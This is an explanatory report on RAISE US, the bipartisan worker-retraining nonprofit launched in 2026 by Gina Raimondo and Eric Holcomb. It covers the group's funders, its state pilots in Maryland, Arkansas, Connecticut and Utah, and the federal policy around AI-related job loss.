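# RAISE US, the worker-retraining nonprofit backed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft

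## What is RAISE US, and why was it founded?

RAISE US is an American nonprofit that works with state governors, employers and colleges to help workers through the economic changes that artificial intelligence (AI) may bring. Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former US commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican and former governor of Indiana, launched it on June 25, 2026. Its leading technology backers, which it calls anchor partners, are Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, so part of its funding comes from AI developers, even though the founders worry about AI's effects. RAISE US is unrelated to the bills known as the RAISE Act.

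RAISE US launched with support from more than two dozen companies and philanthropies. It also had partnerships in Arkansas and Utah, which have Republican governors, and in Connecticut and Maryland, which have Democratic ones. The founders set a target of $1 billion in multi-year commitments and reported that they already had over half of it, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's launch release, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). By late October the total had passed $735 million, according to Allen (2026) in *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*. The founders promised to test incentives for companies that keep and retrain their staff, help for people between jobs, and new kinds of training. They said they would judge all of these by whether workers get and keep good jobs.

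At Harvard University in November 2026, Raimondo said she wants to get the country through the change "without a period of sky-high destabilizing unemployment," as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). That is a narrower aim than saving existing jobs. Both founders want the United States to lead in AI, and Raimondo expects the technology to create new jobs and industries eventually, but she worries about the period before it does. In a launch-day podcast interview, Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* (2026), she said that there was no crisis yet, that companies were still hiring, and that none of the economists and AI executives she had consulted really knew what would happen. Speaking to Brady (2026), in *Two former governors launch a bipartisan coalition*,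 Holcomb asked what the country would do if entry-level unemployment went from 4 percent to 9, then 18, then 30. He meant this as a scenario to prepare for, not a forecast.

### The founders and the people around them

Raimondo's father worked for 30 years at the Bulova watch factory in Providence, Rhode Island, until the company moved production overseas in the 1980s and he lost his job at 56. She told the story in a March 2026 New York Times op-ed, which DT Next reprinted in shortened form. She objects more to the lack of a working plan to get people like him into another job than to the factory closing.

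In July 2020, with tens of thousands of Rhode Island residents out of work in the pandemic, Governor Gina Raimondo started Back to Work RI, a partnership with Google Cloud that offered job training and matched people to open positions. Fortune (2020) reported her view that training alone would not be enough, because finding the right vacancy was one of the biggest barriers. Later, as commerce secretary, she ran the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes US semiconductor factories. Companies could not find enough people trained in tool maintenance and electrical engineering for the new plants, so they pressed states and schools, including Maricopa Community College in Arizona, to build fast certificate courses. RAISE US's training plans follow the same order, with employers naming the skills and colleges then building short courses around them.

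Holcomb served two terms as governor of Indiana and says he made workforce development the centerpiece of his administration. Raimondo, admittedly his partner in RAISE US, told Masters of Scale that his apprenticeship, community college and job-training programs were the best of any governor she served alongside. Brady cites less flattering evidence on both. Brookings research from 2021 found that a large share of Indiana's new jobs were in low-paying industries while middle-wage work disappeared, and another study found that Raimondo reduced unemployment in Rhode Island but did little for job quality. Brady sees this as a sign of how hard the problem is and doesn't blame either governor. The evidence still matters because RAISE US has promised good jobs, and neither founder has a clear record of producing them across a whole state.

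Raimondo is chief executive, Eric Beane is president and chief operating officer, and Janet Foutty is president of corporate partnerships. Raimondo and Holcomb co-chair the organization and sit on its board of directors with Kaya Henderson of the Aspen Institute, Julie Mikuta of Charles and Lynn Schusterman Family Philanthropies (which also supports RAISE US), Cassie Motz of the CollegeBound Foundation and David Sze of Tandem Philanthropies. About 15 employees and consultants oversee the pilots, which take up most of the budget.

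A separate advisory board had 23 members at launch. Several are economists who study work and technology, including David Autor of MIT, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Raj Chetty of the research group Opportunity Insights. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the large federation of American unions, and Ai-jen Poo of the National Domestic Workers Alliance are the only members from worker organizations, which have no seats on the board of directors. Members from finance and big business include Stephen Schwarzman of Blackstone, Ken Mehlman of KKR and Kristen Silverberg of the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. Paul Ryan, the former Republican Speaker of the House, is also a member. Five advisers come from organizations on the launch list of supporters (ADP, Bank of America, Blackstone, Boston Consulting Group and Emerson Collective). The launch release lists nobody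 from the four anchor partners on either board.

### The system they want to change

The United States has no single system for people who lose their jobs. The main federal job-training law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), gives states and local boards money for training and job-search help. It descends from a 1973 law. Congress has cut the funding deeply since then, and planned overhauls have not happened, according to a New York Times report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Big companies aim to ease AI transition for American workers* (2026). Community colleges, which are mostly public and offer two-year degrees and shorter certificates, do much of the teaching. Unemployment insurance replaces part of people's lost wages, normally for up to 26 weeks. States largely run it, so the amount and duration vary considerably by state, according to Blake's *Unemployment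 benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026).

States also generally control their community colleges, set their own business taxes, and decide much about who gets training money, which credentials count and who checks the results. That is why the founders decided to start with governors. But federal law puts conditions on WIOA money and unemployment insurance, and many students pay for college with federal grants, so some of the ideas RAISE US wants to test will eventually run into rules that only Congress can change.

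Much of the argument depends on what kind of help a worker gets. Retraining means teaching a worker the skills for a different job or a changed one. Redeployment means moving a worker to another job with the same employer instead of laying them off, which often requires some retraining first. For example, Microsoft cross-trains its entry-level lawyers in different parts of the company and teaches them AI skills, so it can move them as the work changes. An apprenticeship is a paid job that includes structured training; RAISE US also calls this "earn-and-learn". In Raimondo's example, a manufacturing apprentice earns a wage while learning to read blueprints from a senior technician and taking classes.

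### What the founders think is wrong

Their first complaint is that public money pays for attendance. Raimondo told Masters of Scale that federal student grants, veterans' education benefits and state support for community colleges all reach a school when students enroll, whether or not those students graduate or find work. In the op-ed she pointed to Texas, where community colleges get more state money if they award credentials in high-demand fields. Tying funding to results is sensible, but it needs careful design, because a college whose funding depends on its placement rate has a reason to prefer students who would have found jobs anyway.

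Another problem is that few mid-career adults can go a year without a paycheck to retrain. Raimondo says unemployment insurance does little for them because it replaces only a small part of a white-collar salary, and people lose it if they start a business or go back to school. She also told PBS NewsHour that the program dates from the Great Depression and hasn't been updated since. Some of this is too sweeping, since Congress has amended the program many times and federal law already stops states from cutting off people in state-approved training. Her point about low benefits for better-paid workers is sounder, and it matters more if AI affects office jobs first.

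The founders argue that employers have no incentive to keep workers. In a TED talk that PBS replayed, Raimondo said that a company that announces layoffs today may see its share price jump tomorrow. She wants abandoning workers to cost companies more than retraining them, for example through a state tax break for companies that redeploy people. In the op-ed, she suggested that states also penalize layoffs. The launch release does not name a current tax rule that favors layoffs. The founders also see a collective action problem: each company may do well by cutting staff, but all of them suffer if customers have no wages to spend. Raimondo compares this to chipmaking, which American companies moved abroad one by one for good commercial reasons until the government had to spend tens of billions of dollars to bring some of it back. *Business Plan for America*, from the business group Leadership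 Now Project, supports part of this argument. It describes US workforce programs as fragmented and built for ordinary downturns, and notes that employers often spend too little on training when they are unsure of the return.

Elected officials also have little political reason to risk public money on something new, so RAISE US offers to take on much of the early risk with private money. If a pilot works, the state can take it over and other states can copy it. If mass layoffs come in, say, three years, Congress will have tested models to choose from, along with governors and companies ready to vouch for them. Raimondo's precedent is the Committee for Economic Development, a group of business leaders who planned from 1942 for the return of soldiers to the peacetime economy. She rejects the two best-known alternatives, slowing AI down and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody,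 working or not). She thinks a slowdown is unworkable across the world and that a basic income would give up on work, which she values for more than the pay.

Workforce specialists have had mixed reactions to this plan. Sam Manning, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told the New York Times that state pilots looked like a good way to learn what helps which workers. Jane Oates, who ran the Labor Department's training arm under President Obama, doubted that Raimondo had looked hard enough at what states such as Texas and Massachusetts already do with employers and private capital. Raimondo calls past retraining efforts "ineffective", so the plan depends on the new pilots differing from the old programs in ways that improve results.

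### What Washington had done by November 2026

At Harvard on November 18, Raimondo said she had "almost no confidence" that the federal government would do anything before a massive crisis. President Trump has shown little alarm. When a reporter asked him two days before the launch whether AI could cost truckers their jobs, he said, "Right now, they're not," and added that the biggest problem was finding people to fill all the available jobs (Boak, 2026, *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group*). In September, the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" together with an industry accord, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

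Federal agencies have been doing more on AI and jobs than the president's remarks suggest. The Tampa Free Press reported that the Labor Department and the National Science Foundation agreed to work together on AI skills, helping people move into new kinds of jobs, and labor market research. Digital Watch's *US agencies launch national AI workforce initiative* put the proposed funding at up to $224 million for as many as 56 state and territory hubs, or about $4 million each. The Labor Department is also setting up a data hub on AI's effects. Raimondo has met Keith Sonderling, then the acting labor secretary, and told Chalfant that RAISE US was "very aligned" with much of his approach (*Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants*, 2026).

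Congress, for its part, produced many proposals. By mid-September members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow, as Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted them. Those that bear most directly on jobs include:

- A House bill from Greg Casar and two fellow Democrats, introduced in August, against mass unemployment caused by AI. It would tax AI tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.
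- Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, from September. The companies that benefit most from AI would pay for a federal trust fund for workers, as Kelly explained in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).
- A Senate bill from Ron Wyden, from October, with minimum standards for unemployment benefits. Payments could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent.
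- A House bill with a sponsor from each party, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. It would let companies deduct 30 percent of approved AI training costs, up to $2,500 per worker a year, as Liberty Nation reported.

A bipartisan pair of senators also pressed for better data on how AI affects work (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*, 2026).

Raimondo endorsed the Kelly bill as chief executive of RAISE US, in one of the supporting statements that Kelly published under the title *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). The bill raises its money through a tax on technology companies, so her endorsement is slightly at odds with what she told Chalfant in June, that RAISE US was not planning to enter the national tax debate. In her statement, she praises the bill's purpose but does not mention the tax.

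Her charge against Congress is about half right. Lawmakers were paying attention before any crisis, and in late October CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) found that many of the recent proposals centered on training. But these proposals can't help workers until they pass, and the Casar, Kelly and Wyden bills came from Democrats, who were in the minority in the Senate. Even if she is right about Congress, Washington may still be the right place to push for change. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), a November paper from the think tank Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to enact policies that can help workers today.

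### Four areas of work

RAISE US works in four areas. It helps governors redirect public training money and business incentives, and pays for pilots with states. It designs trials of retraining and redeployment with employers, and asks companies to publicly support helping workers adapt. It funds providers of short, affordable, work-based courses, many of which use AI for teaching or coaching. Its Policy Lab, which takes no corporate money, designs and tests new policies, studies the results and recommends what works to governments and companies.

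## Who funds it, and how much has been promised?

According to Allen, commitments to RAISE US grew from more than $500 million at its launch to more than $735 million on October 29, 2026, when it announced Apple, AT&T, the Bezos family, Google and Walmart as new funders. The October total appears to be the latest, and by that count RAISE US still needs up to $265 million to reach its target. The five new funders promised an average of more than $40 million each if they supplied the whole increase, but earlier funders may also have added to their commitments.

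A multi-year commitment is a promise to pay over several years, so the totals don't show how much money RAISE US has received. PYMNTS reported in *New Bipartisan Non-Profit Aims to Ease AI-Driven Workforce Transition* (2026) that RAISE US planned to spend its first $500 million over three to four years while raising more. That comes to between $125 million and $167 million a year, a more useful figure than the headline total for judging what RAISE US can do. The states also pay for part of the pilots. It is unclear from the announcements how firm the promises are, for example whether a company could stop paying after a bad year or a change of chief executive.

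### Who has promised how much

RAISE US doesn't disclose individual gifts, and no funder appears to have published its own figure. Amazon gave no amount when it announced it was joining, and neither did the Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI executives who provided statements for the launch, so outsiders can't tell what share of the $735 million comes from AI companies. Raimondo's remark in The Philadelphia Inquirer that competing technology companies had agreed to "write big checks" suggests that their share is substantial, but it could be most of the money or well under half. Some amounts should become public eventually, because American foundations have to list their grants in their annual tax returns, though companies that give directly don't.

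The funders' names are public, and the table below groups them by main line of business, using the Rockefeller Foundation's launch release and the October additions that Allen reported.

| Type of funder | At launch, June 2026 | New in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation (the anchor partners) | Google |
| Other technology companies | AMD, Autodesk, Cisco, IBM, ServiceNow, Workday | Apple |
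| Consulting and IT services | Boston Consulting Group, Cognizant, Deloitte, Infosys | |
| Other employers | ADP, Bank of America, Eli Lilly, General Motors, Mastercard, Rockwell Automation, UPS | AT&T, Walmart |
| Investment firms | Blackstone | |
| Foundations and other philanthropies | Arnold Ventures, Blackstone Charitable Foundation, Charles and Lynn Schusterman Family Philanthropies, Emerson Collective, Pivotal, Pritzker Traubert Foundation, Rockefeller Foundation, Stephen A. Schwarzman Foundation | Bezos family |

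AI developers and other technology companies account for 12 of the 35 names. That count is a poor guide to their share of the money, since one large check from Microsoft could outweigh ten small ones from other funders. Even if the amounts were known, the AI industry's share would depend on which companies are counted as part of it. AMD sells chips that run AI models, and Cognizant and Infosys help other companies use AI, so all three benefit as AI spreads.

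Some of the funders are closely connected to each other. Blackstone gives both directly and through its charitable foundation, and its chairman, Stephen Schwarzman, gives through his own. The Bezos family gives separately from Amazon, which Jeff Bezos founded. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that IBM and Workday, two of the employers on the list, have cited AI as a reason for deep job cuts. Meta and Oracle have done the same but are not on the list.

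Before it joined, Google was already funding a commission on AI and the workforce that Raimondo co-chairs. The right-leaning American Enterprise Institute and the left-leaning Urban Institute organized the commission.

The consulting firms Accenture, Boston Consulting Group and McKinsey have worked for RAISE US without charge. In the launch release, RAISE US says their research and advice helped shape its approach. It doesn't give a value for the work or say whether the funding total includes it. Boston Consulting Group is the only one of the three also listed as a funder.

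### The OpenAI Foundation and Bank of America

The anchor partner is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, also named the Foundation as the supporter in his launch statement. Press reports often get two of the funders slightly wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon are funding RAISE US* (2026) and Campus Technology's *AI Giants Back Nonprofit Focused on Workforce Transition* (2026) both name the company instead of the Foundation.

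OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In an October 2025 reorganization, the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This kind of company must pursue a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. When the reorganization closed, the Foundation held a 26 percent stake worth about $130 billion and a right to more shares if the share price rises enough.

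RAISE US is therefore still closely tied to the company, even though the partner's correct name is the OpenAI Foundation. Altman and most of the Foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board, and the Foundation gets richer as the company's value rises. Microsoft held roughly another 27 percent of OpenAI Group at the time of the reorganization, so the Foundation and Microsoft, two of the four anchor partners, together owned just over half of it.

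Whether money comes from a company or a foundation matters for the Policy Lab, which RAISE US has promised to run without corporate contributions. A gift from the OpenAI Foundation is philanthropic in form, so the wording of the promise doesn't clearly rule out using it for the lab. The same is true of money from the Blackstone Charitable Foundation.

Bank of America is the primary corporate sponsor of RAISE US's advanced manufacturing apprenticeship initiative, not of the whole organization, as Campus Technology described it. The bank is not an anchor partner.

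### What the anchor partners said, and what else they pay for

All four anchor partners have their own programs for workers, students or researchers. Amazon and Microsoft have each promised their programs several times the total promised to RAISE US. The sums aren't directly comparable, because these programs run worldwide and some of the help is technology instead of cash.

Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy said he was excited when Raimondo first described the idea, several months before the launch. He presented RAISE US as a way to apply nationally what Amazon had learned from Career Choice, which pays employees' college tuition and certificate fees in advance. Amazon says more than 300,000 employees have earned degrees and certificates through the program over 14 years, including 100,000 in 2025. In June the company promised Career Choice another $1 billion, which it described as part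 of its $2.5 billion Future Ready 2030 pledge.

Future Ready 2030 aims to widen access to education and skills training for at least 50 million people. That is no more than $50 a person, so most will probably get something closer to a free online course than a degree. Career Choice offers much more per worker, but only to Amazon's own staff. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* noted that Amazon was speeding up warehouse automation while funding retraining. GeekWire reported that Jassy attributed the company's recent mass layoffs to a correction of its culture, not to AI.

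Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the country needed a broad partnership to make sure AI helped more people get better jobs. The company's main program is Microsoft Elevate, which it announced in July 2025. Microsoft (2025) promised more than $4 billion over five years to schools, community and technical colleges, and nonprofits around the world. That total includes both cash and donated AI and cloud technology, and the announcement didn't separate the two, so it's hard to tell how much a college could spend on, say, teachers. Microsoft also set a goal of helping 20 million people earn a credential in AI skills within two years.

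A smaller Microsoft program works through unions. Microsoft (2026) reports that it and North America's Building Trades Unions had trained 1,500 instructors by April 2026, when they added free courses in basic AI skills for construction workers. These courses help people use AI in a trade they already have, rather than helping people who have lost a job find a new occupation.

**Anthropic.** Jack Clark, a co-founder, said that AI would change the economy in ways that are hard to anticipate, and that RAISE US would build some of the infrastructure for coping with this. In June 2026 Anthropic also made two commitments of its own, totaling $350 million. Fortune (2026) reported the larger one, $200 million, as a donation to support an economic framework for helping displaced workers. The money goes to research, so most workers will benefit only if governments or employers act on the findings.

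Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says the company will mainly make grants of $5 million to $30 million, and none below $1 million. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits with experience of large field experiments can apply. Several of the topics overlap with RAISE US's plans, including apprenticeships, tax credits for employers that keep their workers, and wage insurance, which temporarily covers part of the pay a laid-off worker loses by taking a lower-paid job. Anthropic is also willing to pay for a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand a promising training program to see whether it still worked at that size. Other topics, such as guaranteed jobs, long-term unconditional income, and which taxes could best spread the gains from AI, go well beyond anything RAISE US has announced.

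The other $150 million is for Claude Corps, a fellowship named after Anthropic's AI model. It will pay 1,000 people $85,000 each to spend a year helping nonprofits use Claude. At least 400 nonprofits will host fellows, so the program also introduces hundreds of organizations to Anthropic's product. Salaries come to $85 million, more than half of the budget. Anthropic planned for the first 100 fellows to start in October 2026 and two more groups to start in March and August 2027. Applicants must have less than two years of full-time work experience, so the program may help young people who can't find a first job, but it excludes the mid-career workers Raimondo is worried about.

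In May 2026, a month before RAISE US launched, the OpenAI Foundation committed an initial $250 million to its own economic program. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* says the money will pay for better measurement of AI's economic effects, near-term help for workers and communities, and new ways of sharing the gains if wages become a smaller part of people's income. The paper doesn't mention RAISE US, so it isn't clear whether the Foundation's gift to the nonprofit comes out of the $250 million or is on top of it.

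Siddarth and Zaremba were also less enthusiastic about retraining than most speakers at the launch. They wrote that the evidence for traditional programs is mixed and that help for workers will probably have to be broader, with easier access to unemployment insurance, for instance. For the longer term, they wanted to study public wealth funds and a shift of taxes from labor to capital. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in August, announced separate grants to 14 projects, led by independent organizations, on economic opportunity and how society can adapt to AI.

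Other technology companies have programs too, many of them for manual and technical trades. Axios listed $50 million from Google for the skilled trades, $350 million from Autodesk for what it calls "AI jobs", and $115 million from Meta for training that guarantees a job in a data center.

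## What is it doing in the states?

RAISE US works with governors through a program called AI-Ready States. Its first four partners are Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and most of the work they have announced together is still planned. Maryland's plans are the most detailed and build on a paid service year the state has run since 2023. RAISE US supports Arkansas's career platform. Connecticut was still working out its pilot in mid-July 2026, and the launch release lists no specific program for Utah.

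### Why it starts with governors

RAISE US starts with governors because states control much of the training system. Community colleges are probably the most useful part of that system because they can turn a governor's workforce policy into courses, as The Philadelphia Inquirer explained. Raimondo also thinks governors "can move faster" than Washington, PYMNTS reported.

Holcomb argues from experience that good workforce ideas start in a statehouse, a community college or a company's HR department, and spread because governors talk to each other. In Connecticut, Dan O'Keefe, the state's commissioner of economic development, told CT Mirror (2026) that the federal government had been "a bit hands off" and that the state felt it had to fill the gap.

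A governor can't do all of this alone, because tax breaks for companies that retrain their staff and new funding formulas for community colleges normally need a vote of the legislature. Pilots are easier to start because they can be small and RAISE US shares the cost. Continuing them is harder, because a legislature has to decide whether to keep paying.

### Maryland's service year

Maryland and RAISE US plan to create more paid service jobs in health care and education, mostly for young people. They would do this through two existing programs that Maryland runs together:

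- The Service Year Option is for state residents aged 18 to 24 who have finished high school or hold an equivalent credential.
- Maryland Corps takes adult residents of any age and has no education requirement.

Members of both work 30 to 40 hours a week for at least nine months at a school, nonprofit, government agency or business. They earn at least $15 an hour and get a taxable $6,000 award if they finish, according to the Maryland Department of Service and Civic Innovation's *Member Guide*. Maryland's minimum wage is also $15, so members on the lowest wage earn more than the legal minimum only if they get the award. The current term lasts at least 41 weeks, so they would earn $18,450 to $24,600, depending on hours, or $24,450 to $30,600 with the award.

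Members spend about ten of their paid hours each week on training and coaching. They take online classes, meet a coach roughly every three weeks and attend a full day of training each month. Some also earn a registered apprenticeship certificate or a trade credential. Applicants must interview with host organizations and accept an offer from one, so the program can grow only as fast as hosts create jobs. More than 200 organizations signed up to host the class that started in September 2025, according to the Maryland Governor's Office's *Governor Moore Launches Third Maryland Corps and Service Year Option Cohort*.

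The host hires the member as an employee and pays the wages and benefits, including health insurance if the member needs it. A state grant then covers part of that cost, and the state pays the $6,000 award. The host's share depends on its type of organization, its budget and how many members it takes, according to the Maryland Department of Service and Civic Innovation's *Partner Guide*.

The host also has to pay first and claim the money back every quarter, according to the Maryland Department of Service and Civic Innovation. Three months of minimum wages come to $5,850 to $7,800 per member, which is a lot for a small charity to advance. RAISE US could help by paying the host's share or covering wages up front, but it hasn't announced how it would provide the money.

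RAISE US intends to help fund a year of service for entry-level workers in Maryland. Raimondo said at Harvard on November 18, 2026, that it was working with Governor Wes Moore on the plan, and her examples were jobs in health care, behavioral health care, teaching and literacy coaching. "We're going to foot the bill for a bunch of it," she said, according to The Harvard Crimson, but its report doesn't give an amount or a starting date. Maryland's program already places members in tutoring and community health, so the money would probably pay for more jobs in fields where the state has some experience.

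RAISE US could afford a large part of the program at its present size. The Diamondback (2025), the University of Maryland's student newspaper, reported that the September 2025 class was the largest so far, with 850 members, and that more than 3,500 people had shown interest. At minimum pay, wages and awards for a class of 850 would cost about $21 million to $26 million, before benefits, coaching and administration. That is between an eighth and a fifth of what RAISE US plans to spend in a year, so it would have to be careful if several other states wanted the same thing.

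The program has grown quickly. Its first class had 280 members, and the law envisioned 2,000 places for high school graduates by 2026, according to Maryland Matters' *Moore launches service year program with fanfare*. Nearly 500 people completed the second class, more than double the previous year's number, according to the Maryland Governor's Office's *Governor Moore Celebrates Second Service Year Option and Maryland Corps Member Commencement*. The third class, even including Maryland Corps members, was less than half the 2,000 envisioned for the following year. The state scheduled a fourth class to run from fall 2026 to summer 2027.

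All of these people joined a state program that predates RAISE US, so RAISE US can't fairly count them among its results. It should count only the places its money adds.

A service year may also be of limited help to workers affected by AI. It suits an 18-year-old who can't find a first job much better than a laid-off accountant of 50. The accountant could join Maryland Corps, but few people with a mortgage could live on $15 an hour for nine months. Some hosts might have hired a young worker anyway, in which case the grant saves them money without creating a job. This is a bigger worry with businesses than with small nonprofits, and the program accepts both.

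The most important unknown is what happens to members after they finish. The state encourages hosts to keep them on as full-time staff, and RAISE US has promised to judge its work by whether people get and keep good jobs. Measuring that would require following members for a year or more and comparing them with similar applicants who didn't get a place. Enough people are interested to make that comparison possible, but hosts choose members by interview and may choose those who would have done well anyway.

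### Maryland's other plans

RAISE US and Maryland also plan a competitive fund, which would award money to the best proposals for new ways of helping people change careers. *Governor Moore Announces New Workforce Partnership with RAISE US*, from the Maryland Governor's Office, doesn't state the fund's size or who could apply.

The third plan is an accelerator that would help displaced workers start their own businesses. It is the part of the Maryland package most clearly aimed at people who have already lost a job. It also relates to Raimondo's complaint that people can lose unemployment benefits when they start a business, but an accelerator can't change the benefit rules. Unless the state finds another way to support people during the first months, the program may mainly attract those with savings or a working spouse.

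Maryland's announcement describes all three plans as future work. The state also promises new incentives for employers to retrain and redeploy workers, again without details. Earlier in 2026, Moore announced two state efforts that are not RAISE US projects: $4 million for hands-on training in priority industries and for local cybersecurity, and an internship program for college seniors and recent graduates.

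### Arkansas and its career platform

Arkansas LAUNCH is an AI-powered website for students and people looking for work. It connects them to personalized learning and to career paths linked to employers, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's launch release. The platform belongs to the state. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders called it "our Arkansas LAUNCH initiative" and said RAISE US would bring resources and expertise, but the release doesn't specify how much money RAISE US would provide or which new features it would pay for.

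Maryland's service year costs tens of thousands of dollars per person, while a website can serve one more user for almost nothing. It could also help people find the right vacancy, a difficulty Raimondo saw as a major barrier in Rhode Island in 2020.

A website can only point people to courses and jobs that exist, and for someone in a rural county with few employers, those jobs may be two hours away. It doesn't pay people's rent while they take a course, and its advice will be poor unless local employers regularly report what they need.

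Neither the launch release nor the July announcement of RAISE US's partnership with the National Governors Association includes figures on how many people have used LAUNCH or found work through it. The number who found work would be more useful than the number who registered. Registrations would be easy to collect and would look impressive, but they are close to the enrollment counts that the founders criticize. Even a count of jobs could overstate LAUNCH's effect, since many people who use a job site would have found work without it.

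### Connecticut's law and its unfinished pilot

Connecticut was already working on AI training before RAISE US arrived. On June 2, 2026, Governor Ned Lamont held a signing ceremony for the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act (CART Act). The law regulates chatbots and minors' use of social media, sets out how employers should use AI, and directs state agencies to support workers as the effects of AI become clearer.

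The law also promotes the Connecticut AI Academy, which offers free online training. Inside Investigator reported that, under legislation from the same session, the state's housing and labor departments will help connect residents to the academy, and nonprofits will help create programs they can teach to others.

The state is also supporting AI pilots at seven schools through its Tech Talent Accelerator, a four-year-old program that brings colleges and businesses together. The pilots include a cybersecurity program at the University of New Haven and an online course at Quinnipiac University on AI in the business side of health care.

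It is much less clear what RAISE US will add. When Lamont announced the partnership on June 29, he committed the state to "practical next steps" on skills, support for families and links to growing careers, but he didn't name a program (Connecticut Governor's Office, *Governor Lamont Announces Connecticut Partnering in RAISE US Initiative*, 2026).

In mid-July the governor's office told CT Mirror that it was still shaping the pilot with help from RAISE US. A RAISE US spokesperson said the group was still setting up in the state and would build on Connecticut's existing industry partnerships. So the partnership had not yet delivered any services to workers, which is reasonable three weeks after its announcement.

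The choice of pilot matters because Connecticut's existing efforts leave a gap. Kelli-Marie Vallieres, who runs the state's Office of Workforce Strategy, and her colleagues want to help students, workers who hope to advance in AI-related fields, and people who need a new job after years in another role. College courses and online AI lessons mostly suit the first two groups and do less for people whose old occupation is shrinking.

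The governor's office counted more than 11,000 jobs since August 2024 for which employers had explicitly sought AI knowledge, a 40 percent increase on the year before. About one in 23 positions requiring a bachelor's or associate's degree called for some AI expertise. Demand is growing fast, but most of these positions still don't call for AI expertise, so a laid-off worker will often need a different kind of course. A RAISE US pilot for mid-career workers would add more than another introductory AI course would.

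### Utah's Pro-Human AI Initiative

Utah has the least detailed public plan of the four states. Governor Spencer Cox said in July that he calls the state's effort the Pro-Human AI Initiative because it aims for a future in which technology works for people. The name refers to Utah's own policy, not a RAISE US program. Cox said the state joined RAISE US because it brings government, employers and educators together, and he described the Policy Lab as a resource for every state.

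Neither the launch release nor the July announcement specifies which Utah workers the pilot would help or how much it would spend on them. AI-Ready States covers apprenticeships, short courses and employer incentives, and the pilot could involve any of these.

### Reaching other states

RAISE US said at its launch that more states would join "in the months ahead", and it repeated this in July. Allen's report on the new funding at the end of October doesn't name any. Raimondo told him the money would let RAISE US expand its work with states and employers "coast to coast". The same week, RAISE US brought more than 50 leaders from technology companies, unions, universities and government to a meeting at Brown University.

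Its main route to the remaining governors is the National Governors Association (NGA), which represents state and territorial governors. On July 31, 2026, the two organizations announced a $1 million partnership to find and spread promising policies, according to the NGA's *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership to Promote States' Efforts*. They will look at the same kinds of policies that RAISE US is testing itself. The sum is less than 1 percent of what RAISE US plans to spend in a year, and the announcement doesn't give each partner's share.

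Timing is one reason for the partnership. Moore expected more than 20 new governors to take office in 2027 and wanted to give them proven policies to start with. New governors have to write a budget and choose priorities within months, so a ready-made proposal has a better chance then than two years later. They also have no workforce program of their own to defend.

Service years may also spread through the National Governors Association (NGA). Moore is leading its 2026–2027 campaign, Service United, which is modeled on Maryland's program and aims to have a million Americans a year in service within a decade. In October, 23 states sent people to Annapolis to discuss how service programs affect employment, according to the NGA's *Gov. Moore Welcomes 23 States to Annapolis to Explore Employment Impacts* (2026).

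States can apply for grants of up to $1.5 million to plan or expand programs. At Maryland's minimum rates, the largest grant would pay the wages and awards of about 50 to 60 people, though federal money from AmeriCorps, the national service program, can help it cover more. The National Governors Association's *Service United* credits the Andrew Carnegie Foundation and the Schultz Family Foundation with supporting the fund and doesn't mention RAISE US.

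In January 2026 the NGA also started a working group with the Center for Civic Futures and McKinsey on AI and the future of work. Advisers to governors from more than 20 states joined, and the group planned to release a roadmap for governors in November. McKinsey has also advised RAISE US for free, so the roadmap and the RAISE US partnership may draw on some of the same ideas.

RAISE US and the NGA will present their findings at the association's winter meeting in Washington on February 18–20, 2027. That is early enough for a new governor's first budget but too early for most results, because RAISE US will have launched less than eight months before and Maryland's current service members will still be at work. Holcomb said in July that RAISE US was "testing real solutions in real states and measuring real outcomes", two weeks after Connecticut's officials said they were still designing their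 pilot. The February findings can describe well-designed policies and older programs with a track record, but they can hardly show whether RAISE US's own pilots get people into lasting jobs.

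## What does it ask of employers, and how would the policies it tests work?

RAISE US asks the companies in its employer coalition to speak publicly in favor of helping workers through the transition and to help design pilots. The Rockefeller Foundation's launch release sets out these terms, which include no promise to avoid layoffs, keep hiring, retrain a minimum number of people or disclose how many jobs AI has replaced. Allen's report on the October funders doesn't mention any such promise either.

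RAISE US has no power over its members' staffing decisions, so it has to change how much it costs companies to keep workers, or what happens to workers who lose their jobs. It wants to test wage insurance, short-time compensation and tax incentives for retraining, which have very different track records. The work is at an early stage. "I'm sorry to say I'm not launching this with a solution," Raimondo told Nawaz and Merchant in June.

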